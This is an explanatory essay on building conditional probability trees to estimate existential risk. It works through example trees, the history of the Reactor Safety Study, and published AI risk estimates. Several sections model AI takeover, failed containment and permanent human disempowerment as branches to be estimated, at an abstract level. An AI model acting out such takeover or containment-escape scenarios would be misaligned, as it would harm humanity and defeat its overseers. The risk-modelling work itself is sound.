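# Rough conditional probability trees for long-run existential risk

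## What a rough probability tree is and how to read one

A conditional probability tree is a diagram for estimating how likely some distant outcome is. It splits the future into branches at a series of forks. Each branch is labeled with its probability, given that everything earlier on the path has happened. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the whole path. Adding the probabilities of all the paths that end in the outcome gives the probability of the outcome.

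Researchers draw such trees for existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of what its future could have held. They can't estimate this risk from past human extinctions the way insurers estimate the risk of house fires from past fires. Instead, the person building the tree breaks one hard question (will humanity get through the next hundred years?) into several smaller ones, gives each a rough answer, and calculates an overall probability from the answers.

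### The numbers on the branches

Most of those rough answers are subjective probabilities, which measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly a person believes something. For example, someone whose probability for rain tomorrow is 0.2 should think 20 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains.

Not knowing how likely an event is doesn't make its probability 50%. Some people reject rough estimates for events without precedent, and insist that the chance of a total nuclear war over the next century must then be 50/50. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, answers them by asking several probability questions at once. Suppose the chance of a war is 50/50 over the next 50 years, and also 50/50 over the next 100. Then there is no chance that the first such war starts in the second half of the century, which nobody believes.

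A conditional probability is the probability of one event assuming another has happened. It is written P(B | A) and read as "B given A". P(B | A) can differ greatly from P(A | B). Nearly every lottery winner bought a ticket, so P(ticket | win) is close to 1, while P(win | ticket) is close to 0.

Reading a tree takes two rules. The chain rule covers a single path:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

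The law of total probability covers an outcome that several paths can reach:

P(B) = P(A) × P(B | A) + P(not A) × P(B | not A)

The second formula works because A and "not A" cover every case and never overlap. A fork with more than two branches has to meet the same condition, so its probabilities must sum to 1.

### The outcome at the end

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. Extinction is the plainest kind, but some existential catastrophes leave survivors. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) describes a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a small population at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never recovers. She also describes a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world.

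Lasting loss of human control means that humans no longer decide what happens to them and cannot regain that power. It differs from extinction because humans may still be alive, and whether it is an existential catastrophe depends on what the new rulers do with the future. Greaves argues that the replacement of humans as the dominant species need not be a catastrophe, provided the successors were also intelligent and sentient. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's six-stage estimate of AI risk, as set out in *AI Probability Trees*, treats this question as a separate stage and gives a 95% chance that permanent disempowerment would amount to existential catastrophe. Because these outcomes differ, two people who both put the risk at 10% may be estimating different things.

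### The example tree

The technology and numbers in the following tree are invented. A dangerous technology, D, arrives with probability 0.5. If it arrives, the safeguards around it fail (F) with probability 0.2. If they fail, existential catastrophe (X) follows with probability 0.5, and if they hold, it never follows. If D never arrives, something else causes a catastrophe with probability 0.02.

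Two paths lead to X:

P(X) = (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.02) = 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06

The chance of catastrophe is therefore 6%, and five sixths of it comes through D. The easiest mistake is to confuse this figure with a conditional one. The 0.5 at the end of the first path is the chance of catastrophe once D has arrived and the safeguards have failed. Given only that D has arrived, the chance is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. All three figures (50%, 10% and 6%) are correct, but only the 6% is the overall chance of catastrophe.

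The zero implies that working safeguards always prevent catastrophe. Replacing it with a 1% chance of catastrophe adds 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.004, which raises the total to 0.064. The change is small here, but a reader should always check which branches the builder has given a probability of zero.

### Three ways to draw it

An event tree starts from the beginning and works forward to every possible ending:

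```
Start
├─ D arrives (0.5)
│  ├─ safeguards fail (0.2)
│  │  ├─ catastrophe (0.5) ........ 0.05
│  │  └─ no catastrophe (0.5) ..... 0.05
│  └─ safeguards hold (0.8)
│     └─ no catastrophe (1.0) ..... 0.40
└─ D does not arrive (0.5)
   ├─ catastrophe (0.02) .......... 0.01
   └─ no catastrophe (0.98) ....... 0.49
```

The probabilities of the five endings sum to 1, which is a quick check on the arithmetic. Of the three drawings, this one is the best for showing the order of events and the only one that lists the good endings as well as the bad. In the second line of endings, for instance, the safeguards fail but the world still avoids catastrophe.

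A fault tree starts from the bad outcome and works backward to the combinations of causes that could produce it:

```
Catastrophe (0.06)
└─ EITHER
   ├─ ALL OF (0.05)
   │  ├─ D arrives (0.5)
   │  ├─ safeguards fail, given D (0.2)
   │  └─ catastrophe follows, given both (0.5)
   └─ ALL OF (0.01)
      ├─ D does not arrive (0.5)
      └─ another cause, given no D (0.02)
```

Engineers call the junctions OR gates and AND gates. A fault tree helps identify places to intervene, because blocking any one item under an AND gate blocks that whole route. The two routes here cannot both happen, so their probabilities can be added. If two causes can occur together, adding their probabilities would count the overlap twice.

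A Bayesian network is a graph of events and the dependencies between them:

```
D ────► F
│       │
└─► X ◄─┘
```

Each event appears once, however many paths lead to it, and the numbers move off the drawing into a table for each event. The table for X looks like this:

| D arrives? | Safeguards fail? | Probability of X |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.5 |
| Yes | No | 0 |
| No | Does not apply | 0.02 |

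This hardly matters with three events, but with twenty yes-or-no questions a full tree can have more than a million endings, while the network still has twenty nodes. Networks are also well suited to updating. Learning that D has arrived raises P(X) from 0.06 to 0.1, and the same tables let an investigator reason backward from a catastrophe to its likely cause (D, with probability 0.05 / 0.06, or about 83%). In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) count explicit causal structure and the ability to incorporate new evidence as the main advantages of networks for AI risk. They warn that large networks require heavy computation and many well-calibrated numbers that experts struggle to supply.

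### From reactors to AI strategy

Nuclear engineers built the first big trees of this kind. Around 1970 the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely, but it had no accident record to calculate a rate from. It recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, who proposed to calculate the probabilities of a great many chains of component failures and combine them. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the commission, was persuaded but uneasy. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes him asking, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

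The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over the project by the time the final report came out in 1975. The *Reactor Safety Study* used event trees and fault trees together. An event tree began with an initial failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and followed what happened as each safety system worked or didn't. At each fork the team needed the chance that a whole system would fail, and often no data existed for that. So they built a fault tree for the system and filled it with data they did have, on pumps, valves and human error.

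The team estimated that each reactor would have a core melt about once in 20,000 years, or a 1 in 200 chance each year for a hundred reactors. Reactors of the relevant type had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel, which is reassuring but far too little experience to check a figure of one in 20,000. The team gave its accident probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of 5 in either direction.

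Critics thought the summary far too confident. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, by agency historian Thomas Wellock, an outside committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the methodology but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and the NRC disavowed the executive summary. The method seemed to have no future. Two months later, in 1979, the accident at Three Mile Island happened, and small coolant leaks and operator error both played a part. The original study had identified both as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, so the structure of its trees proved useful even though its headline number was still discredited.

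Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk and Opportunity*, proposed a probability tree for AI strategy. Its first fork was over which transformative event would come first. He assigned illustrative probabilities of 0.01 to AI that is friendly to human values, 0.52 to unfriendly AI, 0.07 to whole brain emulation (running a human mind as software), 0.35 to doom from another cause, and 0.05 to anything else. He imagined a version with hundreds or thousands of nodes, in which software would vary the inputs to find the actions that most improved the odds.

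Readers raised objections in the comments on the post. One noticed that the conditional probabilities in one of the sample trees didn't sum to 1 under each condition, as the law of total probability requires. Another doubted that anyone could find the total probability of a category as broad as "unfriendly AI", which covers a huge number of different systems. A more basic worry in the discussion was that filling a tree with made-up probabilities might not help.

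### What a made-up number adds

People who don't give a made-up number for a risk usually describe it in words, such as "highly unlikely". In *The Precipice*, a book surveying existential risks, Toby Ord (2020) argues that this is worse. Some people take "highly unlikely" to mean one in four and others one in 50, and when the stakes are high, the phrase starts to suggest a risk small enough to ignore. Ord writes that he would "love to be pinned down" so that other people can see where he has gone wrong.

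Suppose two officials agree that D in the example tree poses a "serious risk". One accepts all of the tree's estimates, but the other thinks the safeguards would fail only 2% of the time, which lowers P(X) to 0.005 + 0.01 = 0.015. Their totals differ by a factor of four, which the phrase "serious risk" hid. If they compare trees, they can see that they disagree only about the safeguards, and discuss those.

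The blog essay *The case against assigning probabilities to existential risk* makes the opposite complaint, that a number implies certainty its author doesn't have. Even a range can mislead, since "10–50%" seems to rule out 51%. Forecasters can fix this by saying how confident they are that the true value lies within the range. The appearance of false precision is harder to avoid, which is the reason for calling these figures ballpark estimates. A ballpark estimate comes with a stated margin of error, often a factor of ten.

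Ord's own table is the best-known example. Aird (2020), who assembled a database of existential risk estimates, records most of its figures. They give Ord's chance of an existential catastrophe from each cause over the next hundred years:

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI that is not aligned with human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
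| Other human-caused risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

Ord warns that the figures are meant to show the right order of magnitude, and that each could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower. With that margin, the AI figure could be anywhere from 1 in 30 to 3 in 10, and the figure for engineered pandemics anywhere from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10. Those ranges overlap, so the table is weak evidence about which of the two risks is greater. The figure for nuclear war would be at most about 1 in 300, well below the bottom of the AI range, so the table still supports ranking AI above nuclear war. The total is just as rough. Treating the rows as independent gives about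 18%, compared with Ord's "1 in 6", or about 17%, and that difference is too small to matter at this level of precision.

Such coarse rounding also hides real changes. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord judged that climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen since the book came out. He gave no new figures, explaining that he had usually rounded the old ones to the nearest factor of 10 and that none of the risks had changed by that much.

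Ord's factor of 3 describes his own uncertainty, but other people's estimates vary much more widely. For asteroids, Aird lists a second estimate within a third of Ord's, but for AI the estimates in the database range from 0.05% to 50%, a thousandfold gap. The estimators weren't all answering quite the same question, but the gap remains after more years of argument. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who added that anyone giving such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

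A gap that size is a sign of deep uncertainty, where people cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Jackson and colleagues see this in catastrophic AI risk, where experts dispute both how the scenarios are structured and the numbers that go into them. In the example tree, doubt about whether safeguards fail 10% or 30% of the time would be ordinary uncertainty. It would be deep uncertainty if one critic said that safeguards and catastrophe are unrelated, a second refused to put any number on D, and a third thought the final outcome wasn't a catastrophe. Robust decision methods are meant for such cases, to find policies that do tolerably well across many rival models.

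## Choosing the outcome, the time span and the branches

Before assigning probabilities, the builder of a tree has to choose, in order, the end outcome, the deadline, the direction of work, the splits, and where to stop splitting. Mistakes at this stage are easy to miss because the arithmetic can be done just as easily on a badly structured tree.

### The end outcome

People often asked Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, how likely a really bad outcome from AI was. In 2023 he answered with a list of estimates, because different versions of the question have different answers. These are his main figures, with "powerful AI" meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete:

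| Outcome | Estimate | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from AI that humans build, 7% from smarter AI that those systems build later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% deaths for other reasons, 15% some other lasting mistake, such as a permanent dystopia |

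One person could quote Christiano at 20% and another at 46%, both correctly, and they could argue without noticing that they mean different events. The 26-point difference comes entirely from futures in which most people are still alive after ten years, but humanity has lost control or made some other mistake it can't undo.

Even this wording was ambiguous. When a reader asked whether "dying" meant everyone, Christiano replied that he had meant more than half of all humans. That could fall far short of extinction, yet the 46% includes the 9% as though the two were the same, and he admitted he had been imprecise there. The imprecision hardly matters for his purposes, since he told readers to treat the figures as having half a significant figure and said he might give 50% one day and 33% the next. It would matter a great deal in a tree that went on to estimate the survivors' chances of rebuilding.

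An outcome also needs a stated assumption about how people respond to the danger. Christiano's figures, including 15% for a takeover by human-built AI, assume a realistic effort to prevent one. He would raise the 15% to about 50% if there were no effort, though he thought "no effort" was too vague to have an exact meaning. Another commenter put the chance of disaster at 95% or more if whatever governments and companies try turns out to be inadequate. Some of the gap between 15% and 95% is real disagreement, but much of it comes from the different conditions.

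The choice of outcome also depends on whether losing control counts as a catastrophe. Christiano counts an AI takeover as damage to humanity's future, while allowing that the result might not be terrible. By contrast, in Barrett and Baum's (2016) *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, an AI that could dominate the world counts as a catastrophe only if it uses that power to cause a disaster. They don't defend this as the right view, but they state it, so readers know what a number from their model would mean.

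### The deadline

One reader of Christiano's list tried to calculate the chance that most humans die if there is a takeover. Dividing the 11% for most humans dying by the 22% for takeover gives 50%, but the reader noticed that the 11% covers only deaths within ten years of powerful AI, while the 22% has no time limit. If takeovers that kill most people after those ten years add another 3 percentage points, the answer becomes 14/22, or 64%. The list therefore supports only an estimate of "at least 50%".

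Christiano had told someone else that nearly all of his takeover probability fell within the ten years. The calculation is still invalid, because a takeover in year eight could lead to most people dying in year twelve. Dividing one probability by another gives a conditional probability only if the first event is part of the second and their time limits match.

A deadline can be a calendar date, such as "by 2050", or a period after an event, such as "within ten years of powerful AI". If powerful AI arrives in 2045 and everyone dies in 2054, the extinction counts under the second deadline but not the first. Converting one kind of estimate into the other requires probabilities for when the event will happen. A calendar date is usually better for a tree that has to inform a budget or a law. A period after an event is better when the tree's builder has views about what the technology would do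 but little idea of when it will arrive.

Permanent outcomes are hard to handle under either kind. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that a society's failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that it never will, and they advise reporting it only as "no recovery by that date". A builder can still choose permanent loss as the outcome, but then the deadline has to apply to the moment when recovery becomes impossible, which people alive at the time may not recognise.

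### Forward or backward

An event tree is the natural choice when timing matters, such as whether safeguards arrive before a dangerous technology or five years after it. An AND gate in a fault tree records only that both arrived. A fault tree works backward from the outcome, which makes it better for finding combinations of causes that nobody would think of by starting from today, but it lacks the check that the probabilities of the endings sum to 1.

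A long-run tree can combine forward and backward reasoning, as the *Reactor Safety Study* did. The builder draws the main sequence forward, then takes the one or two forks that are hardest to judge and works back from each to its causes.

### Branches that exclude each other and cover everything

The branches at a fork have to exclude each other, or the builder will count some futures twice. Take an invented case in which AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and war has a 5% chance. Adding them gives 15%. But some of those futures are in both groups, because AI systems start the war or design the weapons. If the overlap is worth 3%, the correct total is:

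P(AI or war) = 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.12

Builders can repair the tree in two ways. They can draw the overlap as its own branch, which gives AI without war (7%), war without AI (2%) and both together (3%). Or they can use a tie-break rule, such as putting any catastrophe that would not have happened without AI on the AI branch. Builders will choose different rules. Christiano wouldn't describe deaths in a war that followed a burst of AI-driven change as deaths "from AI", but many others would. Either choice works as long as each war appears on only one branch.

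The branches also have to cover every possibility, and nobody can list everything that might happen in a century. So most forks need a residual branch for whatever the other branches leave out. Muehlhauser's sample tree had one with a probability of 0.05. Ord's table lists unforeseen human-caused risks at 1 in 30, the same as engineered pandemics.

### Two trees of AI catastrophe

Barrett and Baum work backward from a catastrophe that a superintelligence causes. Their story starts with a "seed AI", a system able to improve itself, which sets off a "takeoff", a run of ever more intelligent successors. The top of the tree has six conditions, all of which must hold:

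```
Superintelligence catastrophe
└─ ALL OF
   ├─ AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity
   │  └─ ALL OF
   │     ├─ superintelligence from a takeoff is possible
   │     ├─ humans create a seed AI
   │     └─ containment fails
   └─ the AI acts unsafely
      └─ ALL OF
         ├─ human attempts to make its goals safe fail
         ├─ the AI does not make its own goals safe
         └─ nothing deters it
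```

Below these, the tree branches quickly. For example, the seed AI might be a new design or an emulation of a human brain, and each group of possibilities has an "other" node for anything not listed. Safety efforts can fail in five ways: no attempt, bad theory, bad implementation, interference by an adversary, or something else. The model includes all five for each combination of three approaches to safety and two periods (before and during takeoff), which already makes 30 nodes.

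Barrett and Baum put no probabilities on their tree because they thought the numbers too uncertain to set without a lot more research. They were also unsure of its structure. They labeled some gates "AND/OR?" because nobody knows whether one working safety measure would be enough or whether all of them have to work. For example, if four measures each have an independent 50% chance of failing and any one of them is enough, safety fails only when all four do, with probability 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If all four are necessary, the probability is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. Estimating the four inputs more carefully would not correct the error from using the wrong gate. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each version of the gate its own probability. Here a 50/50 split would yield 50%, which reflects the uncertainty but is far from the figure for either version.

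A team at AI Safety Camp, a programme for research projects in the field, built a very different tree in 2026. Sean Herrington led the project. The team wanted a structure that optimists and pessimists could both accept, so it used four yes-or-no splits and left the numbers to the user:

```
Existential catastrophe within 30 years
├─ AI does not make it more likely
└─ AI makes it more likely
   ├─ the danger comes from several AIs
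   └─ the danger comes from one dominant AI
      ├─ it has no internal model of the catastrophe
      └─ it has an internal model of the catastrophe
         ├─ it does not expect the catastrophe
         └─ it expects the catastrophe
```

The user sets a probability for each split and a chance of catastrophe at each of the five endings, nine numbers in all. Labels let the user change the danger (to "everyone dies", say) and the deadline. The two structures compare like this:

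| | Barrett and Baum | AI Safety Camp |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Catastrophe from a self-improving AI | Any danger the user names |
| Deadline | None | The user sets it |
| Possibilities nobody listed | "Other" nodes | The "no" side of each split |
| Numbers | None | Nine |
| Human responses | Five, such as review boards for risky research | No branch for them |

Yes-or-no splits automatically cover every possibility. They also made the team examine branches it would have skipped. Members realised they had been assuming that a dangerous AI would want the catastrophe, and came to think that a well-meaning AI making a terrible mistake was much more likely than they had supposed. But a "no" branch can group unrelated scenarios. The branch for several AIs includes AI systems fighting each other, AI systems conspiring together, and governments panicking about each other's AI, and a user has to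 estimate one combined probability for all three.

The first split is the weakest. Whether AI makes a catastrophe "more likely" is a judgment about causes across all possible futures, so no one could check it afterwards the way they could check whether D arrived. The team says it argued about the definition. Its guide also describes the branches as both independent and mutually exclusive. In the technical sense, mutually exclusive branches with nonzero probability can't be independent, because if one happens, the other can't.

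#### The tools and the missing questions

The AI Safety Camp tree has several tools, including a sensitivity tool that calculates how much the final figure changes when the user slightly changes each input. In the example tree, raising the chance that safeguards fail by one percentage point adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 percentage points to P(X).

The crux tool compares two people's trees and shows which disagreements account for the gap between their totals. In the team's illustration, person A thinks danger from several AIs carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, and B thinks 15%. Adopting B's figure would move A's total by 2.2 percentage points, while adopting A's figure would move B's by 2.4, because A gives that branch a weight of about 44% and B about 48%. Sometimes agreeing on one branch pushes the totals further apart. This happens if A is more pessimistic than B about every other branch, since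 accepting B's more pessimistic view of this one raises A's total further.

Users can also enter ranges. The tool then either draws each value separately at random or moves them all to their extremes together, and it shows how much narrowing one range would narrow the total. It also has preset trees for well-known people in the debate, but an AI generated these from public statements and the people haven't endorsed them, so they are poor evidence of what those people think.

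Two readers complained about what the four splits leave out. One wanted branches for whether AI takeoff would be slow or fast, whether today's alignment methods would keep working, and whether governments would take the risk seriously. The other thought the most important question was whether states would agree to a strong ban. Both doubted that the AI's internal model mattered. The reply was that "AI" includes simple systems, such as missile-detection software that a nuclear power trusts to retaliate, and that some branches in a shared tree will always be meaningless to some users.

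That is fair, but the omission is still serious. A user who expects a ban can allow for it only by lowering several of the nine numbers by hand, and the crux tool will then show disagreements about those numbers when people actually disagree about politics. A builder can leave out a question if its answer changes little, but a question whose answer would change most of the other numbers belongs near the top of the tree.

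#### Existential outcomes without a disaster

Barrett and Baum's tree has a different gap. Every path runs through a takeoff and ends in a disaster, so the tree leaves out the possibility that people slowly hand over so many decisions to AI that they can't take them back. Barrett and Baum deliberately modeled only one type of scenario, so their tree can't be used to estimate total AI risk.

Sienicki and Sienicki write the missing part into the formula. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and E an existential outcome. Then:

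P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(E and not C)

This is the law of total probability again, but the last term is easy to forget when a builder starts from disasters. With invented values of 0.10 for P(C), 0.2 for P(E | C) and 0.03 for the last term, P(E) is 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05. Leaving the term out would cut the answer to 0.02. Sienicki and Sienicki allow this only if the builder explicitly assumes that the term is zero. They also define E as any of three endpoints (extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment). Since these can overlap, a builder can't simply add their separate probabilities.

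### When branches go missing

A residual branch should protect against omissions like these, but people are bad at estimating its probability. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012) tested this in *Fault Trees*, a study first published in 1978, using a familiar problem, a car that won't start.

College students looked at a fault tree and estimated how many of every 100 times a car fails to start were due to each branch. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) plus "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees that each left out three of the named branches. The causes left out now belonged under "all other problems", so the estimate for that branch should have risen by their combined share.

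It grew much too little. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report these averages, including a repeat with professional mechanics who had about 15 years' experience:

| Group | Branches on the tree | Share given to "other" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | All six | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 22.7% | 61.1% |
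| 13 mechanics | All six | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Battery, fuel, engine | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The "should" column is the sum of what the full-tree group gave to the missing branches and to "other", which for the first pruned tree is 19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 + 7.8 = 46.8. Students gave the residual branch about a third of the "should" figure, and mechanics gave it about half. Both groups gave the shortfall to the branches they could see. Among students, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%, although nothing about batteries had changed.

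The mechanics' groups were tiny, and the benchmark was other people's opinion rather than garage records. But the effect was large, and the same team found it again in a second study, where people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures of every kind to be less likely. This second result is more worrying for a builder of risk trees, because it suggests that forgotten branches can lower the total as well as distort the shares. Mechanics also have weekly experience with cars that won't start, while nobody has comparable experience with existential catastrophes.

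### Why splitting a branch raises its total

In the car study, Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch more importance in total when it was presented as two branches. Adding detail to a tree without splitting its branches had only small effects.

Tversky and Koehler (1994) explain this in *Support Theory* by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. "Natural causes" and "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" cover the same deaths, but the longer description reminds people of more ways to die, so they give it a higher probability. Describing the alternatives to an event in more detail lowers the probability people give to the event itself.

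Tversky and Koehler tested whether people simply take the extra detail as a hint from the experimenter. They had people take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The average answers for the different digits still added up to more than 100%, even though a phone number can't be a hint about family size.

The effect can also reverse. The psychologist Wisniewski and two colleagues found that unpacking a category into untypical examples lowered its judged probability. A builder who illustrates "engineered pandemic" with a bizarre plot may therefore give it a lower probability than one who gives no example. So a builder can't correct for splitting by subtracting a fixed amount from every detailed branch.

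People who know very little also tend to spread probability evenly over whatever options they see, so their answer depends on how someone else divided up the options. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* sets out a replication of research on this habit, with a target of 600 Americans. The reset button on the AI Safety Camp tree does the same thing by setting every value to 50%. Danger from several AIs then gets a weight of 25% and a single AI that expects the catastrophe gets 6.25%, only because the first is two splits down the tree and the second is four.

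### Sizing the residual branch and knowing when to stop

The remedies below follow from these experiments, though the experiments didn't test them.

The easiest check is to estimate important branches twice, once whole and once in pieces. If "engineered pandemic" gets 3% as a single branch and 6% as the sum of four scenarios, the wording has changed the estimate by a factor of two, and neither number is necessarily right. Branches at the same level should also get similar amounts of detail. A tree with twelve AI scenarios and one branch marked "war" will tend to favour AI just because AI is divided more finely.

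Builders should make a first guess at the residual branch before they have thought much about the named ones. Outsiders can then look for omissions, and interviews with experts can also reveal new branches. History gives a rougher check. A list of threats to humanity from 1930 would probably have left out nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and misaligned AI. Those three account for about 13 of the 19 percentage points in the total from adding up the risks in Ord's table. One century is limited evidence, and Ord's figures are themselves guesses, but together they make a residual share of 5% look too low for a tree that runs to 2126.

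The builder can then stress-test the guess by doubling and tripling it, since people in the car study gave "other" between a third and a half of what it needed. In the example tree, the chance of catastrophe from another cause is 0.02 if D never arrives. Tripling it gives:

P(X) = 0.05 + (0.5 × 0.06) = 0.08

The tree also includes other causes only in futures without D, but an asteroid could still strike after D arrived and the safeguards worked. Using the same 0.06 on that path adds 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.024 and brings the total to about 10%, compared with the original 6%, with no change to the numbers for D itself.

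A residual branch needs a second number as well, for how often the outcome follows once the future has gone somewhere nobody listed. One commenter on Christiano's figures set aside 33% for futures that fit none of the usual categories. The rest of that estimate works out as follows:

- 0.67 × 0.1 = 7% for catastrophic misuse of AI
- 0.67 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 24% for an AI takeover
- 0.67 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 36% for a good outcome

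The commenter gave the chance of doom as 31%, the sum of the first two. That is only a minimum, because it assumes no doom in the third of the probability left unlisted. If all of that third ended in doom, the total would be 64%. If doom were as likely there as in the listed outcomes, it would be 46%.

A tree should have more levels only where another split could noticeably change the total. A branch can't add more to the outcome's probability than the branch's own probability. In the example tree, the path where D arrives and the safeguards fail has a probability of 0.1, so splitting it could make a noticeable difference. A path with a probability of 0.001 isn't worth splitting when the total is 0.06 and could be off by a factor of three. The builder should also stop when the parts are no easier to estimate than the whole. For example, splitting "catastrophe follows" by which government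 reacts first would replace one guess with six worse ones. Multiplying long chains of guesses may also introduce bias.

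## Putting numbers on the branches

For most branches, the best starting point is a base rate, how often something similar has happened before. In October 2024 Samotsvety, a forecasting group, estimated how likely various hazards were to kill more than a million people in any one of the next ten years. They counted four natural pandemics on that scale in the previous hundred years (the flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968, HIV/AIDS and COVID). That rate, 4% a year, gives a 33.5% chance of at least one in ten years (1 − 0.96¹⁰).

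They then looked for reasons to adjust that figure. Better treatments and the lessons of COVID were reasons to lower it, while globalisation, antibiotic resistance and public reluctance to accept more restrictions were reasons to raise it. The six individual estimates ranged from 10% to 30%, all below the base rate.

### One branch at a time

The same approach works for any branch, in four steps:

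1. Find a base rate, a trend or a bound.
2. List what makes this case different, and which way each difference pushes the number.
3. Imagine that the earlier branches have happened, and ask what else would then be true.
4. Write down a low figure and a high figure, and only then a best guess.

In one branch of the example tree, safeguards fail once D has arrived. Suppose 20 past technologies resemble D, and safeguards failed badly for three of them. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another failure as (failures + 1) / (cases + 2), which is 4/22, or 18%. This is close to the raw frequency of 15%, but unlike the raw frequency, Laplace's estimate is never zero for something that hasn't happened yet. If most of the failures were long ago, the trend suggests a lower figure. D may also spread faster than the older technologies, which would raise the figure.

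The third step is the easiest to skip. If D has arrived, several states may have raced to build it, so rushed safeguards are more likely than they look from today. For the next branch, catastrophe given failure, the builder also has to imagine that the safeguards have failed. That suggests that people ignored warnings and that the institutions that would handle the aftermath may be weak too. A builder who pictures today's world plus one accident will probably give too low a number.

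After all this, the builder might write 5% to 50%, with a best guess of 20%. Choosing the ends of the range first makes it harder to pick a favourite number and add a token margin around it.

Sometimes there are several reasonable base rates. Samotsvety considered how often the Earth gets a solar storm as strong as the one in 1859. Laplace's rule gives about 11% per decade, while a statistical extrapolation from smaller storms gives 0.7%. Someone building a tree who finds a gap like that should record both figures and widen the range to reflect them.

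Even if an event has never happened, the record may put an upper bound on its probability. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that the lack of biological weapons attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on that risk. For example, if attacks had a 10% chance each year, the chance of 30 years without one would be about 4%. A rate much above 10% is therefore hard to believe, but 30 years without an attack would be consistent with either 1% or 0.001%.

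### Checking that the numbers fit together

When someone estimates several probabilities separately, the estimates often contradict each other. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) describes "overwhelming evidence" that ordinary judgments about which events are more likely routinely break even basic rules of probability.

A builder can catch many contradictions by asking for four numbers: P(F), P(X | F), P(X | not F) and P(X). It is best to ask for P(X) first, or on another day, because anyone who has just given the other three can calculate it. The law of total probability then says what P(X) should be. In the example tree, the first three numbers are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.011, which give:

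P(X) = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.011 = 0.06

The 0.1 is the overall chance that D arrives and its safeguards fail. The 0.011 comes from the path where D never arrives and something else causes a catastrophe. That path has a probability of 0.01, and dividing it by 0.9, the probability of all futures without a safeguard failure, gives 0.011.

Now suppose someone gives 0.1 for P(F), 0.5 for P(X | F), 0.05 for P(X | not F) and 0.04 for P(X). The first three imply a total of 0.05 + 0.045 = 0.095, more than twice the stated 0.04. To find the repair, the builder can change one number at a time and calculate what it would have to be:

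| Number to change | Current value | Value that would fit the other three |
|---|---|---|
| P(X) | 0.04 | 0.095 |
| P(F) | 0.1 | −0.02 (impossible) |
| P(X given F) | 0.5 | −0.05 (impossible) |
| P(X given not F) | 0.05 | −0.01 (impossible) |

The person must either accept 9.5% or change at least two numbers. The total may not be the least accurate of the four, so replacing it isn't always the best fix. Here the person might admit that 0.05 just meant "small", and that 0.01 is closer to what they believe. The total then becomes 0.05 + 0.009 = 0.059, which gives them a reason to raise their 4% to about 6%.

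One Samotsvety forecaster's figures for AI pass this test. The forecaster gave a 40% chance of artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within ten years, and put the chance that AI kills a million people in a year at 70% with superintelligence and 20% without it. The overall chance is then 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%, which matches one of the six overall figures the group published for AI.

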